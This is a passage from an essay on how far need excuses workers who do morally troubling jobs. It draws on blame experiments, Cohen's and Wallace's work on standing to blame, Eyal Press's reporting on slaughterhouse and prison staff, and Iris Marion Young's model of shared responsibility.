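In a study reported by the University of Illinois (2020), participants read about a man called John who lied to keep money he had found. Those told that John was poor tended to think he had good reasons, and they rated him less immoral than those told he was wealthy did. But his wealth also affected judgments of his character when the researchers replaced the lie with an offence unrelated to money. Needing money can't excuse such an offence, so some of the difference probably comes from general sympathy for the poor or dislike of the rich.

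*Love, Money, and Blame* (2026) reports three studies, with a total of 893 participants, about fictional criminals who had grown up in hardship. In the first study, a childhood in poverty reduced blame but not punishment. In the third, it reduced both, especially for crimes that the offender could plausibly have committed because he needed money. The larger effect for those crimes suggests that people take account of need itself. However, the studies varied the offenders' upbringing, not their present options.

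Sympathy also depends on things that have nothing to do with how much a person needs the money:

- In Conder, Jaeger and Lane (2023), *Law and Order*, 132 people decided how to punish a wrongdoer. His difficult circumstances reduced the punishment only if people learned of them before they learned what he had done. A second study, with 316 people, found the same effect of order across a range of offences. A newspaper profile that opens on the killing line and mentions the rent at the end may therefore do the worker little good.
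- Álamo-Hernández, Paladino and colleagues (2026), in *How Sympathy Shapes Moral Judgments of Economic Transgressors*, found among 285 people that sympathy for a wrongdoer depended on how they explained his economic position.
- The wrongdoer's race can matter. Gilbert, Guinn and Reppucci (2024), in *Intersection of race and socio-economic status on criminal judgments*, found that high status reduced blame for Black juveniles but increased it for White ones.

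Large payments also reduce blame. In *Money, moral transgressions, and blame* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2013), 160 people watched someone lie for money and blamed the liar more if the sum was small. Another 184 saw pictures of a person knocking somebody over to get money, and they also blamed the person more if the sum was small. This fits the earlier suggestion that a huge salary may make one greedy researcher slightly less blameworthy than another. But the experiments compare one paid wrongdoer with another, so they don't show that people would excuse a millionaire as readily as a woman facing eviction.

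None of these experiments involves somebody who takes an ordinary job at a company that does harm. The wrongdoers are mostly liars, thieves and other offenders, who act once and alone. A slaughterhouse worker does legal work alongside hundreds of other people for years. Observers might blame her less because her share of the harm is small, or more because she has had so long to leave. Researchers could test such a case directly by describing her savings and job applications to people who object to killing animals and to people who don't, then asking both groups whether she was forced to take the job.

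### Disagreeing about choice

Suppose her two brothers-in-law, a vegan and a butcher, disagree about whether she had to take the job, though they agree about how little she had saved and which employers had turned her down. If people judge workers as they judge the captain, the vegan will think that refusing the job was right and therefore open to her. The butcher will say that she had no choice, because he thinks refusing would have been as pointless as the captain keeping his cargo and going down with it. They could argue at length about practical matters such as bus timetables and unemployment benefit, even though their disagreement comes from their views about animals.

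The butcher readily believes that the worker was forced, but he thinks she did nothing wrong and so has nothing to excuse. She needs to persuade the vegan, but his disapproval makes him less likely to believe she was forced. The effect should be strongest for workers like her, whose options are bad but not hopeless. The arms engineer has other job offers, so even people who admire his missiles would find it hard to say that he was forced to design them.

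The vegan may be biased, or he may be using the word "forced" correctly. Knobe, in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, argues that moral considerations are part of the basic abilities people use to make sense of the world. On that view, people make no mistake when they consider how wrong it is for a man to drown his wife in judging whether he was forced to do it. Several philosophers would agree. In Kiener's account of coercion, for instance, it matters what a person was entitled to do to escape a threat, and a man is entitled to throw cargo overboard to save himself, but not people.

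The experiments support only some moralised accounts. By Nozick's rule, a storm can't make a choice non-voluntary, because it wrongs nobody. Yet in one of Young and Phillips's experiments, people gave an average of 5.39 out of 7 to the claim that a storm forced the sailor or the captain to throw cargo overboard. The average fell to 2.83 for throwing passengers overboard. The wrongness of the act made the difference, and nobody had violated the rights of the person who did it. So ordinary usage fits Kiener's question about entitlement better than Nozick's rule.

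Young and Phillips think people adjust their answers to suit the blame they want to assign. Their best evidence is the inconsistency, since people should give the same answer about the captain and the sailor even if their concept of force is moralised. *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* instead explains the answers by which alternatives seem relevant. Someone thinking about the sailor may notice that he could have refused, while someone thinking about the captain may notice that he need not have given the order. This would explain the answers without supposing that anyone was looking for a person to blame. It would not make them correct, because whether the sailor was forced can't depend on which man the story focuses on.

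The vegan can therefore defend part of his reaction. He may reasonably hold that a person needs a stronger reason to kill than to stack shelves, and he may express this by saying that she wasn't forced. But he can't then use her freedom as evidence that she is to blame, because he relied on the wrongness of the work to conclude that she was free. The butcher has the same problem if he defends the job by saying she had no choice. They would do better to drop the word "forced" and ask how soon she would have lost her home, which has the same answer for both of them, and then how much hardship a person should accept to avoid killing animals.

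## Who is entitled to blame workers who act from need?

Suppose the vegan is right, and we could fairly have expected his sister-in-law to refuse the slaughterhouse job. He still may not be entitled to condemn her for taking it. A person in a position to condemn someone has *standing to blame*, and a critic can lack it even when everything he says is true. If the butcher changed his mind about animals and called her a killer, she could reasonably object that he had been selling the meat.

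### Look who's talking

G. A. Cohen examined this kind of reply in *Casting the First Stone* (2006). He began with a radio interview in which Israel's ambassador to Britain acknowledged that Palestinians had some legitimate grievances but said that nothing could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. Cohen asked whether Israel's spokesman was in a position to condemn the attacks, which Cohen himself did not defend. He said a critic can be silenced by pointing out either that he has done the same thing or worse, or that he helped to bring the wrong about, for example by ordering it, supplying the means or leaving the wrongdoer no reasonable alternative. Cohen thought both replies applied to Israel.

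A later reply with the same main title, *Casting the first stone*, argues that Cohen had no standing to condemn Israel because his condemnation was ungrounded and came from anger. Anger seems a poor test of standing, because most blame is angry and some angry blame is fair.

Neither of Cohen's replies shows that the act was right. A doctor who smokes gives good advice when she tells a patient to stop, but the patient may resent a lecture from her on weakness of will. R. Jay Wallace explains the resentment by saying that a hypocrite exposes other people to a kind of criticism from which he protects himself, and so does not treat them as equals.

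The second reply matters more to workers in need, because it lets them tell a critic, "You left me no choice." But it works only against people who helped to put them in that position. It does not apply to Gordon Marino, who was comfortable and felt he should not condemn a cigarette worker with a family to support, unless he had some part in the worker's poverty. Comfort alone can't remove a person's standing to blame, or few jurors could convict a hungry thief. Marino's hesitation makes more sense as doubt about how he would have acted in the worker's place. Primo Levi gave a similar doubt as one of his reasons for suspending judgement on the special squads.

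### Good people and dirty work

In 1948 the American sociologist Everett Hughes spent a semester in Frankfurt and asked educated Germans about the Nazi years. The journalist Eyal Press retells one of these conversations in the Center for Court Innovation's *The Question of Dirty Work* (2021). An architect told Hughes that he was ashamed of what had happened, but that the pressure had been terrible and people like him had had no choice. He then said that the Jews had been a problem and had taken all the good jobs. This weakens his claim that he had no choice, because it suggests that fear was not his only reason for keeping quiet.

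In *Good People and Dirty Work*, Hughes (1962) argued that the people who carried out the persecution acted as agents for respectable citizens like the architect. These citizens had not openly supported it, but they had asked few questions because at some level they were not displeased, and so gave what Hughes called an "unconscious mandate". He meant the essay as a warning to North Americans, who tolerated lynching and police torture.

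Press took up the idea in his book *Dirty Work* (2021), about American prison staff, slaughterhouse workers, drone operators and oil workers. He defines dirty work as morally troubling activity that a society depends on and quietly condones but does not want to hear much about. He thinks the idea fits a democracy better than a dictatorship, because voters have some say in what the state does. In *American runs on 'dirty work'* (2021), he adds that harsh judgments of the workers are not necessarily wrong but hide everyone else's part in the work.

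### A counsellor's silence

The book's first chapter, *Dual Loyalties*, tells the story of Harriet Krzykowski, who became a mental health counsellor at the Dade Correctional Institution, a Florida state prison, in 2010. She was 30, with two young children and an unemployed husband. The family lived at her mother's house and relied on Krzykowski's $12 an hour, food stamps and occasional loans. According to Press's interview in Fresh Air's *This Book Introduces You To The People Doing Your 'Dirty Work'* (2021), she said she would have taken another job if she could have got one.

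Prisoners told Krzykowski that guards were starving them. Her supervisor said that inmates were not to be trusted and that staff needed a good relationship with security. After she complained by email that guards kept closing the exercise yard, the guards began leaving her alone with groups of prisoners. One of those times, a psychotic prisoner groped her.

In June 2012 a prisoner with schizophrenia, Darren Rainey, soiled his cell and refused to clean it. Guards locked him in a shower and hosed him with water at 180°F (82°C). He died with burns on 90 per cent of his body. Krzykowski heard about it from nurses the next day. She thought someone on the inside had to report it, "but it's not going to be me". A colleague, George Mallinckrodt, had reported a beating the year before and soon lost his job, officially for taking long lunches. "We couldn't have afforded it," Krzykowski said. Nobody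 on the mental health staff reported Rainey's death.

She struggled with guilt and shame, stopped eating properly, and her hair fell out. Doctors eventually diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder. Even after she left the prison, she would think of Rainey when she tested the water for her children's bath.

Krzykowski had no part in the killing, so the charge against her is that she kept silent. Her need for the wage and her fear of the guards are a strong excuse, though perhaps not a complete one. Harold Hempstead, a prisoner whose cell was below the shower, depended on the same guards and still filed complaints about the death. Krzykowski was the only counsellor who did not press him to keep quiet. But when he asked if she would back him up, she said yes without knowing whether she would.

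Her colleagues are in no position to blame her, because they kept silent too. Mallinckrodt can blame her, because he took the risk that she refused to take. Voters in Florida have less standing than he does, because they elected the politicians who set the state's mental health budget. Bill Curtis, a former guard at another prison, told Press that the people of Florida "get what they pay for", and the state spent less per head on mental health than any other except Idaho.

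The same voters can still demand a trial for the guards who put Rainey in the shower. Even if these voters tolerated an underfunded prison, the lack of money did not require anyone to scald a man. Press himself thinks the guards deserve to be shamed and prosecuted, though nobody charged them.

### Shoppers, shareholders and voters

People who buy a product give someone a reason to make it. *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation* (Brock, 2016) compares shoppers who buy sweatshop goods to a dealer in stolen paintings, without whom the thief would not have stolen them. Repeat buyers also signal that they will overlook the next wrong. So someone who eats chicken every day is in a poor position to condemn a worker for killing chickens.

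Brock means well-off shoppers who know roughly how factories treat their workers and could afford to buy something else. A packer who buys cheap chicken because she can't afford other food has an excuse both as a worker and as a shopper.

A critic's standing depends on what he is criticising. Dave Davies, the host of *Fresh Air*, recalled passing a pork slaughterhouse in Philadelphia and seeing a man kick live pigs so hard that the truck shook. Someone who eats bacon can object to that, because nobody has to kick a pig to produce bacon. He has less standing to criticise a worker who handles the animals roughly because the line moves too fast, if it is run at that speed to keep his bacon cheap.

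A critic's standing to blame also depends on how large a part he plays in the wrong himself. A shoplifter can condemn an armed robber. Similarly, a pensioner who knows that his fund holds a few arms shares may criticise an engineer for volunteering to design a deadlier missile, but he is badly placed to criticise the engineer for making a living from the arms trade. A subscriber to an AI company's chatbot is in much the same position towards the company's researchers. The critics' involvement does not excuse the engineer or the researchers, since neither the pensioner nor the subscriber left them without other jobs.

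Vegans seem to share no responsibility for the meat industry because they buy no meat. Some reviewers of Press's book raised a similar objection, which he recounts in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Former RSF Visiting Journalist Eyal Press Discusses His Book*. They argued that vegetarians take no part in industrial meat production and that much of the country opposes mass imprisonment. Press concedes that he generalizes broadly, but replies that both major political parties built the prison system over decades.

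But suppose the vegan voted to cut unemployment benefit, and his sister-in-law took the slaughterhouse job when her benefit ran out. If he blames her, she can fairly reply that he helped make the job so hard to refuse, even though he has not helped to kill any animals. She could not fairly say this if he had voted against the cut and lost.

### Young's shared responsibility

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that shoppers and voters could be responsible for an injustice without being guilty of it. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she describes Sandy, a single mother whose landlord is selling her building to a developer. Sandy can't afford anything suitable nearby, so she spends her savings on a car to commute from a cheaper area to her job in a distant suburb. She finds a flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance,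 which she no longer has. She and her children face homelessness, although everyone she dealt with followed the usual rules and may have treated her decently.

Young contrasts two models of responsibility. Under the *liability model*, we look for the people who caused a particular harm and blame them. Under her *social connection model*, everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust structure shares a duty to work with others to change it, whether or not they are to blame. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit from the structure, their interest in changing it and their ability to act with others.

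The slaughterhouse worker whose bus route closed for lack of passengers is in a position like Sandy's. On Young's model, her employer, her neighbours and people who buy cheap meat should all help to improve her options. She shares the duty because she has an interest in the change, though she may be able to do little. In the Aspen Institute's *Essential Jobs, Inequality, and "Dirty Work"* (2021), Press says a Texas poultry plant he studied had a union, but none of the workers he interviewed belonged to it because they did not think it stood up for them. He also thinks one shopper who switches to humanely labelled meat will change little unless many others do the same.

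Guilty people could try to escape blame by pointing to the structure. Young tries to prevent this by keeping the liability model for people who commit identifiable wrongs. Under that model, the guards at Dade would be guilty, and so would a slaughterhouse that bribed an official to stop the bus. Her structural model also explains the worker's poverty better than it explains what the worker does to others. It may show that many people should have given the worker a better option, but it does not show whether she should have taken the job.

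In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raises a different objection. She argues that if people had a duty to act last year and did nothing, they should be to blame for that now. Young allows us to criticise them for doing too little but not to blame them, so their duty always lies in the future and they are never guilty of neglecting it. Nussbaum seems right. A voter who has just learned how the local slaughterhouse recruits its staff may be blameless. But a voter who has known for ten years and could easily have supported better benefits is to blame, and also has less standing to blame the staff.

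### Workers who reject the excuse

Blaming conditions can go too far. If everything a poor worker does is explained by budgets, class and other people's votes, she no longer seems to decide anything. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted resenting a person with taking an "objective attitude" to him, as someone to manage, treat or cure. A competent adult may find being viewed this way more insulting than being blamed.

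Curtis argued that guards with little training and too few colleagues learn to keep order by force, but he did not think these conditions explained everything. He kept a diary about fellow officers he called serial bullies, and he deplored their cruelty. He had worked under similar pressures and could see that some guards went well beyond what the job demanded.

Press admits that plenty of prison staff say the work doesn't trouble them. A jail warden in Colorado told him that those were the staff who worried him. Press also cites a study that, as he recalls, found that corrections workers had a 39 per cent higher suicide risk than other people of working age. Danger and long hours could explain that alarming figure as well as guilt could. And if a guard's distress and his calm both count as signs of a wounded conscience, nothing he says about himself could show that his conscience is unharmed.

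Outsiders can also misunderstand why a worker is upset. The poultry workers Press met in Texas were mostly women from Mexico. They cried because supervisors refused them toilet breaks to keep the line moving, and some brought spare trousers to work. An outsider who came to forgive them for killing chickens would have missed this complaint.

Other workers defend what they do. The Week's *Is your job evil?* describes interviews with advertising staff by the sociologists Andrew C. Cohen and Shai Dromi. One person with a tobacco client opposed selling tobacco, but argued that people who choose to smoke deserve advertising that helps them find a better or cheaper product. The argument is weak, but it is a justification, and a critic who replies that the speaker must have needed the money has not answered it.

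Criticism can make people more attached to their jobs. The Economist's *Why employees want to work in vilified industries* (2022) reports a study by Thomas Roulet of Cambridge University, who found that job satisfaction rose at firms facing disapproval if the staff thought the criticism was illegitimate. A slaughterhouse worker has an easy reason to think criticism of her work is illegitimate if her critics eat meat.

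If a man on a slaughterhouse killing line says he is there because he likes the work, a critic should take him at his word. But a worker can have an excuse even if she is too proud to claim it. A woman who took the job to avoid eviction, for example, may hate to sound helpless and so say that she chose it freely.

### What the victims may say

A widow who loses her savings to a captive in a fraud compound can complain to him even if she once cheated on her taxes, because he took the money from her. The guards' threats may excuse him, but he can't answer her complaint by pointing out that other people are hypocrites. Animals can't complain for themselves, so the slaughterhouse worker will hear complaints on their behalf only from people like the vegan, whose own conduct the worker can question.

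Press describes a ceremony at a veterans' hospital in Philadelphia, where one man sobbed as he told of calling in an airstrike that killed dozens of Iraqi civilians. Members of the audience linked arms around him and the other veterans and chanted that they shared responsibility with them for all they had seen and done. They had good reason to say this, as citizens of the country that had sent him to war, but they could not forgive him on behalf of the Iraqi families.
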